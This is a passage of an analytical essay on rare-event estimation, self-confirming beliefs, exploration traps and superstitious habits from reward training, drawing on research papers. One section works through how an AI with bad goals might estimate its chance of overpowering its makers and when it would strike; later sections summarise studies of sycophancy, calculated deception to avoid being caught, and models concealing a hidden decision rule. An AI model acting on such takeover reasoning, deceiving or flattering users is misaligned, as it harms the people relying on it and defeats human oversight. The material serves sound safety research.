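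Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian in no danger from Earth's volcanoes, who studies the same geological record as Jack on Earth. Although only Jill could have found that life on Earth had ended, they have the same information about eruptions, and Thomas sees no reason for their estimates to differ. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point with Russian roulette. A player who doesn't know which of two guns she picked up, and who survives pulling the trigger, should become more confident that she has the safer one, even though she couldn't have observed her own death.

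The case against anthropic shadow depends on a premise about when people should match their confidence to known chances, and Thomas acknowledges that philosophers dispute it. They disagree, for example, about whether a person's own existence favors theories on which more observers exist. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* argues that people who hold either of the two main positions in that dispute should reject the shadow.

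If Thomas is right, people can apply the 3/*n* rule to their own survival. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, considered events that would destroy whole regions of space. To avoid the supposed bias, they used the ages of planets and concluded, at 95 percent confidence, that such events happen at most once every 2.5 billion years on average. Thomas uses the full 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang, all without such an event, and dividing by 3 gives a limit of once every 4.5 billion years or so. This method works only for dangers that were present throughout the record, so it doesn't apply to those from a new technology.

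### Facts that appear once in the training data

For a language model, the counterpart of a rare event is a fact that hardly anyone writes down. The key tool here is a method from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, published by Good in 1953, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. Suppose a naturalist has logged 1,000 birds, and 50 of them belong to species that appear only once in her notebook. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species she has never logged is then about 5 percent, because if she set aside each bird in turn, exactly those 50 would belong to species missing from the other 999.

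Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, applied this to arbitrary facts, the kind that no rule lets a reader work out, such as what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday. If half of such facts in the training text appear only once, then about half of those in any further text would be new to the model. A model that imitates the text well will produce unfamiliar statements of this kind about as often as real text does. It can't tell which are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so almost everything it makes up is false. Kalai and Vempala prove that, with a probability of at least 99 percent,

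rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*,

where *n* is the number of training documents. A calibrated model is one whose probabilities match actual frequencies, like a forecaster who is right about rain on 30 percent of the days she gives it a 30 percent chance.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". Let *s* be the share of the *N* training examples whose question gets an answer only once, W the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and δ a measure of miscalibration. Then, again with a probability of at least 99 percent,

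error rate ≥ *s* − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

For birthdays, W is 364. With a billion training examples and *s* = 0.2, the bound is 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0050 − δ, so a calibrated model gives a wrong date at least 19 percent of the time. They also show that some calibrated model could keep its errors to about 20 percent, which leaves little room between the two figures. (The bound doesn't imply that models forget what they read once. The facts seen once serve to estimate how many the model never saw.)

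The logarithmic score that rewards accurate prediction also pushes δ toward zero. If a model gave its likelier answers too much or too little probability overall, rescaling those probabilities would improve its score, so training tends to remove the error. The same pressure therefore leads the model to make false statements about arbitrary facts.

But a false statement needn't express a false belief. A model that gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365 accurately represents its uncertainty, and produces a falsehood only when it has to name one date. Developers can avoid the bound by giving up calibration, for instance by making the model answer "I don't know" whenever a question isn't in its database. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage such answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so even a wild guess has a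 better expected score. They suggest deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, which makes guessing worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above *t*. At *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on very simple models that pick each item in a list from the one before it. They trained these models on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of the models' statements that were false rose from almost zero to about half. In further experiments, including some on larger language models, repeating as little as 5 percent of the training examples reduced false statements by up to 40 percent. The repetition made the models overconfident about things they had learned well, so they invented less.

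Both proofs assume that the training text has no errors and that the facts follow no pattern. Real text contains errors, which would make matters worse, but many real facts do follow patterns. A model can learn the rule that makes 572 smaller than 120,523 without having seen those numbers together. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, note that under the original assumptions a model could almost never guess an unseen fact correctly. They add a "frontier" of unseen claims that the data makes plausible but doesn't settle. If each of these claims has an even chance of being true, a model that asserts them will make, on average, one discovery for every falsehood. In their experiments on materials and DNA sequences, models trained on more facts that appeared only once made more correct predictions about results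 published later. A shortage of direct observations therefore limits a model much less when the unseen cases resemble the seen ones.

### An AI's untested estimate of its own power

An AI might have to judge its chances at something nobody has tried, such as overpowering the people who made it. With no attempts, *n* = 0 and (1 − *p*)ⁿ equals 1 for every *p*, so the AI's record fits any chance of success equally well. This estimate is central to Yudkowsky's account of the danger in his list on MIRI's website, where he expects an AI with bad goals to hide them until it has "near-certainty of victory". He also observes that people get no second try after a sufficiently catastrophic mistake. An AI whose attempt fails may get no second try either, because people would notice and respond.

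Suppose the AI values a successful strike at 1, a failed one at 0 and continued cooperation at 0.9. It will then strike if it puts its chance of success above 90 percent. If it believes the chance is 95 percent when it is really 50, striking lowers its expected value from 0.9 to 0.5. By the 3/*n* rule, direct evidence that its chance of failure was below 1 percent would take about 300 successes in a row, so near-certainty would have to come from another source.

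The AI could check its record on the separate parts of a plan, such as finding flaws in software, persuading people or running a long project unsupervised. It could also study coups and cyberattacks, run simulations, or see what happened to other AI systems that attempted something smaller. But a plan with ten independent steps, each 95 percent reliable, works only about 60 percent of the time, and the steps may not be independent. People who suspect nothing also behave differently from people who know they are under attack, and a realistic rehearsal could expose the AI. Yudkowsky expects systems much smarter than people to learn from far less evidence. In principle, ten well-chosen yes-or-no observations can pick out one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities. But the AI may have no observations relevant to a defense its makers have kept secret.

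The estimate would probably be too high, for several reasons. An AI that compares many plans will tend to choose one it has overrated. If 100 plans each have a true chance of 50 percent, and its estimates are typically off by 10 percentage points in either direction, the best-looking plan will appear to have about a 75 percent chance. The AI could correct for this if it knew how large its errors were, but it would normally learn that from failures. Its calculation will also leave out obstacles it hasn't thought of. Training that rewards guessing could raise the estimate further, as could any general overconfidence like that measured in current models.

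An AI's estimate of its chance of taking over may also be too low. The text it learns from is older than the AI and mostly describes weaker systems, so the AI may underrate its own abilities. Developers may also train it to describe those abilities modestly. If it counts every past year without an AI takeover as a failed trial, it will conclude that success is very unlikely, even though no system like it existed in those years. And while its makers may have defenses it doesn't know about, they may also have weaknesses they haven't noticed.

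None of this shows whether a typical AI would overestimate or underestimate its chances of success, but the attempts that occur should come disproportionately from systems that overestimated them. If many systems with bad goals each estimate their own chances, the most overconfident will tend to act first, even if the average estimate is accurate. Their failures would correct their estimates and warn everyone else, provided the attempt left people able to respond. A system that underestimates its chances makes no attempt, so it never gets evidence that it could have won. Its developers would see only cooperation, which could end if a later test or a newly discovered weakness raised its estimate.

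## Beliefs that hide the evidence against them

An AI that never tries to take over because it underestimates its chances has a self-confirming belief, like the cook who makes no soufflés because she thinks her oven ruins them. In both cases, the belief prevents the action that would produce evidence against it. The cook's belief about her safety switch goes untested for a different reason, which is that electrical faults are rare whatever she believes.

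Self-fulfilling beliefs, unlike self-confirming ones, become true because people hold them. If enough depositors believe that a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. The cook's belief stays false, because her oven would bake a soufflé well. If she made soufflés but opened the oven door every two minutes, they would collapse, and her belief that they would fail would be self-fulfilling. Only self-confirming beliefs are a problem for the claim that reality corrects false beliefs, since a belief that has come true no longer needs correcting.

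### Quitting the better option

Suppose an agent chooses between two options, round after round. The safe option always pays 0.5. The risky one pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, so it is better by 0.1 a round on average. The agent knows what the safe option pays but not the risky option's odds, and it starts with a uniform prior, which treats every chance of success from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *s* successes and *f* failures, its estimate of the chance of success is

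(*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2).

The agent always takes the option that looks best, and takes the risky one if they tie. Its estimate for the risky option is at least one half exactly when the number of successes, *s*, is at least the number of failures, *f*, so it quits that option as soon as failures outnumber successes. It then never goes back, because only another try could change the count.

Let *x* be the probability that this ever happens. The first try fails with probability 0.4, and the agent quits at once. If the first try succeeds, the agent quits only if it later loses its lead of one, which has probability *x*, and then falls one behind, which again has probability *x*. So

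*x* = 0.4 + 0.6*x*².

The solutions are 1 and 2/3. The answer is 2/3, because successes outnumber failures in the long run, so an agent that gets well ahead will probably stay ahead. Two agents in three therefore abandon the better option for good, most of them after a single failure. Their predictions keep coming true because they expect 0.5 from the safe option and get it every time.

The opposite mistake doesn't last. If the risky option succeeded only 40 percent of the time, some agents would overrate it after a lucky start, but they would keep choosing it until they had failed often enough to stop overrating it. Every such agent would eventually quit, after five tries on average.

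This agent never gives up anything now to learn something useful later, but a more far-sighted agent can also keep a false belief. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, the economist Michael Rothschild (1974) studied a shop that weighs the future correctly but does not know how many customers each price will attract. (A two-armed bandit is a slot machine with two levers and unknown odds.) The shop can still settle permanently on the wrong price.

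The same is true in the example. Suppose the agent values each round's payoff at 90 percent of the previous round's, and its first two tries both fail. Its estimate is now 1/4, so one more try would lose it 0.25 on average compared with the safe option. Even if that try revealed the exact odds, the agent could expect only about 0.516 in each later round instead of 0.5, and those gains together are worth only 0.14 today, so quitting is the right decision given what it knows. Since the first two tries both fail 16 percent of the time, at least 16 percent of these patient agents give up the better option for good.

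### Hot stoves and stinging bees

Mark Twain wrote of a cat that sat on a hot stove lid and would never again sit on any stove lid, hot or cold. Denrell and March (2001) named the "hot stove effect" after this cat in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. People and organizations often seem averse to risk and change, and observers usually attribute this to their character. Denrell and March offer another explanation, that learners repeat what has worked and so stop collecting information about what hasn't. The agent in the example fits this explanation, since it cares only about average payoffs, but anyone who watched it choose the safe option for years would conclude that it disliked risk.

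Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the effect to learners who try an option less often after a bad result but don't give it up completely. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, and people try it nine more times after a first success but only once more after a first failure. On average, the first group will estimate the success rate at 55 percent and the second group at 25 percent. The average across both groups is 40 percent, below the true rate of 50 percent, although nobody has misread any evidence.

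Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, tested whether people hold on to false beliefs of this kind, which they call learning traps. Participants saw cartoon bees that varied in four features, such as whether they had spots or stripes and whether they had antennae. Approaching a friendly bee earned 1 point, and approaching a dangerous one lost 3. Participants who avoided a bee scored nothing and didn't find out which kind it was. A bee was dangerous only if it had a particular combination of two features, such as spots and antennae.

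Of the 16 possible bees, 4 are dangerous. Someone who knows the full rule earns 12 points across all 16. Someone who avoids every spotted bee never gets stung but earns only 8 points, because they also avoid four friendly bees. Rich and Gureckis attribute the trap to selective attention. A participant who gets stung notices the spots but not the antennae, then avoids the bees that would show that spots alone are harmless. About 45 percent of participants ended up with a one-feature rule, and about 20 percent learned the full one.

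The result has held up. The replication atlas entry FORRT's *The limits of learning* lists a successful 2023 repeat of the first experiment, with an effect size of 0.46 compared with 0.60 in the original. In the second experiment of Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2024), *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?*, 19 people who had settled on a one-feature rule went through another 64 bees on their own. None of them found the full rule, even though a programming error had shown them their running score during the test rounds, from which they could have worked out which bees were friendly.

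Other participants could watch a partner's choices, but not the results. Of the 25 trapped people whose partner used the full rule, about a third went on to learn it. When the partner used a different one-feature rule, over 90 percent stayed trapped, although this partner also approached friendly bees that the participants were avoiding. Budiono and colleagues suggest that another person's rule is hard to infer, and that participants may have dismissed a partner who seemed incompetent.

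The trap is weaker in some conditions. *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (2021) found that fewer people fell into it when losses were frequent. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, preschoolers and young schoolchildren approached more often than adults and learned the true structure better, though such exploration can lose points. The adults' caution is harder to defend than the patient agent's, because approaching a random spotted bee in the original game would have lost 1 point on average, and knowing the full rule was worth 4 points for every 16 bees.

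### Self-confirming equilibrium

Economists have a general description of how false beliefs and sensible choices can sustain each other. In a Nash equilibrium, each person's action is the best response to what the others do. In 1993, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proposed a weaker condition, the self-confirming equilibrium. Each person still acts as well as possible given their beliefs, but those beliefs have to be right only about what people actually see. They can be wrong about what would follow from actions that nobody takes. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* explains the idea by distinguishing passive from active learning. People learn the consequences of their own actions passively, but they have to experiment to learn the consequences of anything else.

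Some false beliefs survive experiments better than others. *Superstition and Rational Learning* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) takes its example from the Code of Hammurabi, a set of Babylonian laws that required some accused people to jump into a river. Survival counted as proof of innocence. The system relied on the belief that the guilty were more likely to drown. The paper calls any such false belief a superstition, not just rituals that people keep up after a chance reward. If people would believe this about the river, the lawmakers could have used a simpler system and taught that lightning strikes the guilty dead.

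But one theft is enough to test whether lightning strikes thieves. A young person has good reason to try it, since learning that no lightning comes would make every later theft safer. Testing the river takes two unusual steps. Someone must commit a crime, and a witness must then accuse an innocent person to see whether the river exposes the lie. While people believe in the river, crimes are rare, so few witnesses get the chance. A witness who did learn the truth would seldom be able to use it again, so the experiment is hardly worth the danger. Fudenberg and Levine conclude that false beliefs are more likely to last when they concern events two or more steps away from what people normally do. People who are patient and reason well will therefore give up some self-confirming beliefs but keep others.

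### When no hypothesis is true

The agent that quit the risky option had the true odds among its hypotheses, and would have found them if it had kept trying. A misspecified model is a set of hypotheses that does not include the truth, so no amount of evidence can lead to it. With enough data, a learner that updates correctly will settle on whichever hypothesis predicts that data least badly. The usual measure of badness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

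D(Q‖Q_θ) = Σ Q(*y*) ln [Q(*y*)/Q_θ(*y*)],

where Q(*y*) is the true probability of outcome *y* and Q_θ(*y*) is the probability under hypothesis θ. It is the average amount by which the hypothesis falls short of the truth on the logarithmic score that developers use to train AI systems.

When all of a learner's hypotheses are wrong, which one is least bad can depend on what she does. Suppose a shopkeeper assumes that each dollar she adds to the price loses her the same number of customers, when the real relationship is a curve. She will find the straight line that best fits sales at the prices she has charged, then charge the price that would be best if the line were right. If sales at that price fit the same line, she has no reason to change her price or her line.

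The economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo defined this resting point in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014). Each agent takes the best action given its belief, and that belief includes only the hypotheses that come closest to the truth on the data the agents' actions produce. They prove that if agents' behavior settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium. Nash and self-confirming equilibria are special cases in which the agents' hypotheses include the truth.

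### "Epistemic Traps"

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to language models. The researchers begin with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. A model can either agree with a false statement or correct it, and the user then approves or doesn't. In their theory, the model assumes that agreeing wins approval with probability θ and correcting wins it with probability 1 − θ, so it can't represent a user who usually approves of both.

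Let p_A and p_C be the true approval rates for agreeing and correcting, and let π be the share of the time that the model agrees. The least bad value of θ is then

θ = π p_A + (1 − π)(1 − p_C).

Suppose users approve 60 percent of agreements and 80 percent of corrections. A model that always agrees arrives at θ = 0.6. It concludes that corrections would win approval only 40 percent of the time and goes on agreeing. A model that always corrects arrives at θ = 0.2, expects little approval for agreeing, and goes on correcting. In this example, the habit of agreeing sustains itself once the model agrees more than 75 percent of the time. Other approval rates lead to other outcomes:

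| Approval for agreeing | Approval for correcting | Model with one number for both | Model that knows both rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | Corrects | Corrects |
| 80% | 20% | Agrees | Agrees |
| 60% | 80% | Keeps whichever habit it has | Corrects |
| 20% | 40% | Switches back and forth | Corrects |

In the last row, each action does worse than the model expects and makes the other action look better than it is. Xu and colleagues conclude that rewarding honesty more than agreement isn't enough to guarantee lasting honesty in such a model. Honesty is the only lasting outcome when corrections win approval more than half the time and agreements win it less than half the time. They apply the same mathematics to a model that chooses between fluent falsehoods and the truth.

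The third row describes a self-confirming belief. A model that always agrees predicts 60 percent approval and gets it, so it has no evidence of an error. If it sometimes issued corrections, they would win approval 80 percent of the time, and no single value of θ would fit both approval rates. A model able to test its own assumptions could then detect that they were too narrow.

In their second theoretical model, an agent gets 10 for acting honestly, 100 for deceiving without being caught, and −100 for being caught. Deceiving has the higher expected payoff if the chance of being caught is below (100 − 10)/(100 + 100) = 0.45. The agent's estimate of that chance must stay within a fixed range. If the range stops at 0.1, the agent will always deceive, however often people catch it. If the range starts at 0.9, it will always be honest, even if nobody would ever catch it. If the range includes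 values on both sides of 0.45, an agent with a high estimate can stay honest because it never tests that estimate by deceiving.

The overconfident agent's belief isn't self-confirming, because the agent receives evidence against it every time people catch the agent. If they catch it ten times in a row, that run had a probability of one in ten billion under even its most cautious hypothesis. The belief survives because the agent has no better hypothesis to adopt, so the fourth condition of correction fails, not the second.

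Xu and colleagues then ran experiments on six models, including DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Nano. In the sycophancy experiment, simulated users made false statements, such as "the Earth is flat", and the model chose whether to agree with them or correct them. The researchers instructed it to maximize a satisfaction score of 0 or 1 and to look at the history to see what earned it. Each run had 50 rounds, and the model could see the last ten. They tried 100 combinations of approval rates, with ten runs of each.

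The models' choices broadly matched the table. They were almost always honest when only honesty won approval, and almost always sycophantic when only agreement did. When both usually won approval, some runs settled on honesty and others on sycophancy. When neither usually did, the models often switched between the two.

That pattern doesn't show that the models held the false belief that the theory describes. The agent with the safe and risky options tracks each one separately and can still get stuck on the worse one. A model that tracked each action separately and always chose the one with the better recent record would also stick with one action when both usually won approval, and switch often when both usually failed. Xu and colleagues assume that the models had learned to treat approval and agreement as the same thing, but measured only the models' choices. They could have asked each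 model how often the other action would win approval. If a model always agreed and got 60 percent approval, the theory predicts that it would answer 40 percent.

The deception experiment is weaker evidence still, because the researchers wrote the beliefs into the instructions. They told the overconfident models to put the risk of getting caught below 10 percent, adding that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". These models chose deception almost every time, even when it always failed. The pessimistic models, told to put the risk above 90 percent, almost never chose it, even when it always worked. Both results show that the models followed instructions. The researchers told a third group to estimate the risk from how often they had been caught, but to keep the estimate between 10 and 60 percent. These models deceived less as the risk rose, but often continued after it passed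 45 percent. Their short memory may explain this, since after ten honest rounds the visible history contains no failures.

The theory is sound, and it shows how a system could keep making a harmful mistake while reasoning correctly from its assumptions. The experiments show behavior that fits the theory, but they don't show a model forming a false belief on its own and keeping it despite feedback.

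### An ideal agent that never explores

A more capable learner might avoid these problems by considering more hypotheses. The limiting case is AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It considers every environment that a computer program could describe, updates their probabilities perfectly, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No real machine could run it. Its model isn't misspecified in any computable world, but it still depends on the probability it initially gives each environment.

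*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how a bad prior can leave an agent with a false belief that it never corrects. For any fixed policy, such as doing nothing, there is a possible "hell" environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. As long as the agent follows the policy, hell and the normal world produce the same observations, so no evidence can shift probability from one to the other.

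Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the agent starts out 99 percent sure that it lives in the hell environment. It then expects an average reward of at most 0.01 from departing from the policy, even if the normal world would give it the maximum reward forever. If the policy is to do nothing, and the agent expects an average reward of 0.02 from that, it will do nothing. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. They prove that for any computable policy, some such prior makes AIXI follow the policy as long as its expected reward stays above a chosen threshold.

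They built this prior to cause trouble, and an agent would be unlucky to start with it. But more reasonable priors can also end exploration. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example in which one action always pays 0.5. The other pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is an even chance that it will never pay. Trying the second action at the start is worthwhile. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability it assigns to the action never paying rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455 on average, less than the safe 0.5, so the agent stops trying the second action and won't find out if it starts paying at step 150.

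AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes. A bad prior does much less harm to an agent that only predicts a sequence. Leike and Hutter point out that changing such an agent's prior changes the limit on its total errors by at most a constant. A language model in its first stage of training resembles this kind of agent, because its predictions don't affect which document comes next. Self-confirming beliefs become possible when a system learns from the results of its own choices.

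### Exploring enough to be certain

One remedy is to make the agent explore more than its expected reward justifies. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if it were true. In the example with the safe and risky options, an agent that has failed once still gives the risky option a 25 percent chance of being better, so with Thompson sampling it would go back to that option about a quarter of the time. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent called Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more. In every computable environment, Inq's expected reward eventually approaches the best that is still possible from its current position.

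The agent may ruin its position before that guarantee takes effect. Cohen and colleagues prove that any agent with this guarantee will, with probability 1, either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so. They call the second outcome incapacitation because an agent with normal powers in the real world could always find some way to destroy itself. The proof assumes that the true environment offers no way to keep getting nearly perfect rewards forever.

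Suppose the agent has tried some dangerous action *n* times and plans never to try it again. Some computable environment matches everything it has seen but gives perfect rewards forever after try *n* + 1. An agent guaranteed to do well in every computable environment must do well in that one too, so it has to try again. The same reasoning applies after every try. If each attempt has at least a 1-in-1,000 chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 5,000 attempts is below 1 percent, and that chance falls toward zero as the attempts continue.

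One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he couldn't settle the question. Most people settle it by watching other things fall and assuming that they would fall too. That is a good inference, but it rules out some computable worlds without testing them. An agent with the strict guarantee can't do that. The theorem shows that an agent in a dangerous world must expose itself to ruin to be certain of eventually acting as well as possible in every computable environment. It doesn't imply that every good learner comes to ruin.

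Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human pilot if the task is flying. Mentee lets the mentor act when it expects to learn a lot, which happens less and less often. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor, and it can do better by making fuller use of what it has seen. Leaving exploration to a careful mentor is safer, but Mentee can keep a false belief about any action the mentor never takes.

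## Superstition and causal confusion in learned behavior

Self-confirming beliefs last because their holders never encounter evidence against them. A superstition can last even when such evidence appears several times a minute, as it did for the hungry pigeons in B. F. Skinner's 1948 experiment.

### Pigeons fed by a clock

For *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner put each of eight pigeons in a cage for a few minutes a day while a clock swung a food hopper within reach, usually every 15 seconds. Nothing the birds did affected the food, but six of them developed a clear routine. One turned counter-clockwise two or three times between feedings, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads from side to side.

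Skinner explained this by accidental reward. A bird happens to be turning when the food appears, so it turns more often, which makes it more likely to be turning when the food next appears. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) call this a positive feedback loop. Even after Skinner quit feeding a bird that had taken to hopping from side to side, it hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped.

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure with four pigeons and recorded what each bird did in every second between feedings. They found two kinds of behavior. Soon after eating, the birds turned in circles, flapped their wings or pecked the floor, and these activities rarely coincided with food. As the next feeding approached, all four came to peck at the wall around the food opening.

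If the routines had arisen by accident alone, the birds should have differed more. The early sessions fit Skinner's account even less well. Three of the four birds at first kept their heads in the food opening, so food followed this behavior most often. On his account it should have grown stronger, but pecking abruptly replaced it. Pigeons peck at food, and Staddon and Simmelhag conclude that most of the birds had come to respond to the approaching mealtime as they would to the food itself. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain every case. Skinner stood by his observation, writing in a passage on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection* page that he had repeated it many times, often as a lecture demonstration.

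Pigeons can judge cause and effect better when they have something to compare. According to Inside Science, the psychologist Peter Killeen found in 1977 that they could tell whether their own action had caused a result about as well as people could. When food comes on a fixed schedule, a pecking bird has little to compare, because pecking doesn't stop the food from arriving on time. Learning from others can also keep a superstition going. In the experiment reported in *Behavior and illusions*, people who worked alone soon lost their superstitious habits or showed them less, while people who learned from others kept them.

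### When acting on a false cause pays

The biologists Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko asked in 2009 when natural selection would favor treating one event as the cause of another. Inside Science illustrates their answer with a mouse that hears a rustle in the grass and bets that it is a cat. Running away pays if

*p* × *b* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that a cat made the noise, *b* is the loss the mouse avoids by running from a real cat, and *c* is what it loses by running.

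Suppose a cat causes 1 in 50 of the rustles a mouse hears. Getting caught would be a loss of 1,000 units, and each escape uses 5. Running prevents an average loss of 20 units, so the mouse should run every time, although there will be no cat 49 times out of 50. It can do this without any false belief, because running is the best choice given the true odds. Now suppose that leaves overhead rustle just as often, that cats never cause this, and that the mouse can't tell the two sounds apart. The chance that a cat caused a given rustle falls to 1 in 100, but running still prevents an average loss of 10 units, so the mouse will flee from leaves for its whole life. Foster and Kokko show that selection can favor lumping false causes with real ones when animals have trouble separating them.

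When a response takes less time or effort, a smaller chance *p* that it helps is enough to justify it. A cook who taps the oven door twice loses perhaps a second, so even a tiny chance that tapping helps would be enough.

### How reward training treats a useless habit

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries something, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned it. Suppose a model has a habit, such as restating each question before answering, and does this with probability *p*. An adjustable number θ controls the habit, with *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). After each attempt, a basic version of the method compares the reward with the average. If the reward was higher, the method moves θ toward whatever the model just did, and if it was lower, away from it. The average push on θ is then proportional to

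*p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward with the habit − average reward without it).

If the habit has no effect on reward, the bracket is zero. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) makes a similar point about single tokens, the words or word pieces that a language model writes one at a time. A token gets credit exactly when it raises the chance of eventually reaching a correct solution.

That is true on average, but training works from small samples. Suppose the model makes four attempts at a question, two of them correct, and the habit appears in two of the four by chance. There is a 1/6 chance that it appears in both correct attempts and grows stronger, and a 1/6 chance that it appears in both wrong ones and grows weaker. Otherwise it stays the same. Over many updates the habit drifts, and the drift slows as *p* approaches 0 or 1 because the factor *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks. A useless habit can therefore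 become nearly universal by luck and stay that way.

If the habit reduces the model's reward by *c* units, the average push becomes −*c* × *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the model performs the habit. This works against the habit at every value of *p* between 0 and 1. But at *p* = 0.99, the push is only about 1/25 as strong as at *p* = 0.5, because a model that almost never omits the habit gets little data on how it would do without it. Superstitions can therefore come to resemble self-confirming beliefs.

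The drift matters most when one reward covers a long series of actions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how developers train models to reason. The model writes a whole solution, a checker scores it, and the update makes successful solutions more probable. Every step in a correct solution gets credit, whether or not it helped. In *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, 1a3orn (2025) compares this to an athlete who wins some important games in red socks and then wears them to every important game. 1a3orn offers this as one of six possible reasons why models sometimes fill their reasoning with repeated, apparently meaningless words, and predicts that if this explanation is right, removing the words will do little or no harm.

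### Reasoning steps that do no work

Researchers have tested that prediction on more ordinary reasoning. *Do models say what they learn?* describes a language model that was trained to judge loan applications and rewarded for following a simple hidden rule, such as approving all Canadians. The model learned to follow the rule but rarely mentioned it, writing instead about other features of the application. In *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, one of the experimenters made the trained model answer without writing any reasoning. Its accuracy fell from 99.5 percent to 73.6 percent, or to 81.3 percent when the instructions no longer asked for reasoning.

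The essay concludes that the reasoning was mostly left over from training, and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. That may be right, but the drop isn't small. If half the applications deserved approval, guessing would score 50 percent, so the model would have lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing.

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the final answer. To measure whether the reasoning mattered, they cut the reasoning off after each token, made the model answer at once, and recorded how far the probability of its eventual answer had shifted. A score of zero means the model would have given the same answer without the reasoning. The score fell during training on 19 of the 40 puzzles, and on 18 it ended below 0.1.

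The researchers also trained models to answer directly. Direct answering was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average on tasks where the reasoning had ended up both unimportant and too vague for another model to follow. On the other tasks, reasoning was better by 18 points. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) reports on a chess model that reasons in internal numbers instead of words. Reinforcement raised its share of legal moves from 48 to 61 percent, but the experiments found no evidence that the model relied on the content of its reasoning either before or after reinforcement.

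Larger models also write reasoning steps that barely affect their answers. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) slightly altered the numbers in individual reasoning steps and measured the effect on the answer. On a standard set of mathematics problems, about 35 percent of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a very large open model, had almost no effect. For the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B, the figure was nearly 60 percent. Removing the least influential half of the steps largely preserved accuracy. After training on its own shortened reasoning, one model used 488 tokens per problem instead of 732, with the same accuracy.

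When a model checks a calculation that is already correct, the check doesn't change the answer, but it can still be worth writing because it could catch an error in another case. Zhao and colleagues partly address this by inserting errors before a correct check. The model sometimes recovered the right answer and sometimes gave the wrong one despite the check.

None of these experiments watched a useless habit start by chance. The models already wrote out reasoning when reward training began, often because their instructions told them to, so the results show habits surviving more clearly than they show habits forming. Reward training can also make reasoning more useful. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) reports that steps which did nothing to advance the solution fell from 21.4 to 14.2 percent of the total. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) finds that most general-purpose models needed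 fewer than 18 percent of their steps, while two models trained by reinforcement on reasoning tasks, o4-mini and R1, depended on theirs. (That comparison doesn't isolate the training, since the models differ in many other ways.)

The formula implies that a useless habit should disappear once it is penalized, and some evidence supports this. *Reason-RFT* (2025) compares two versions of a model that interprets images. The version first trained on long worked examples kept writing at length throughout reward training, although it was only about as accurate as the other on one task. The researchers attribute this to the lack of any penalty for length. Useless text does sometimes shrink. In *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a model that chose among several candidate answers soon wrote very little reasoning, and often just repeated the placeholder from its instructions.

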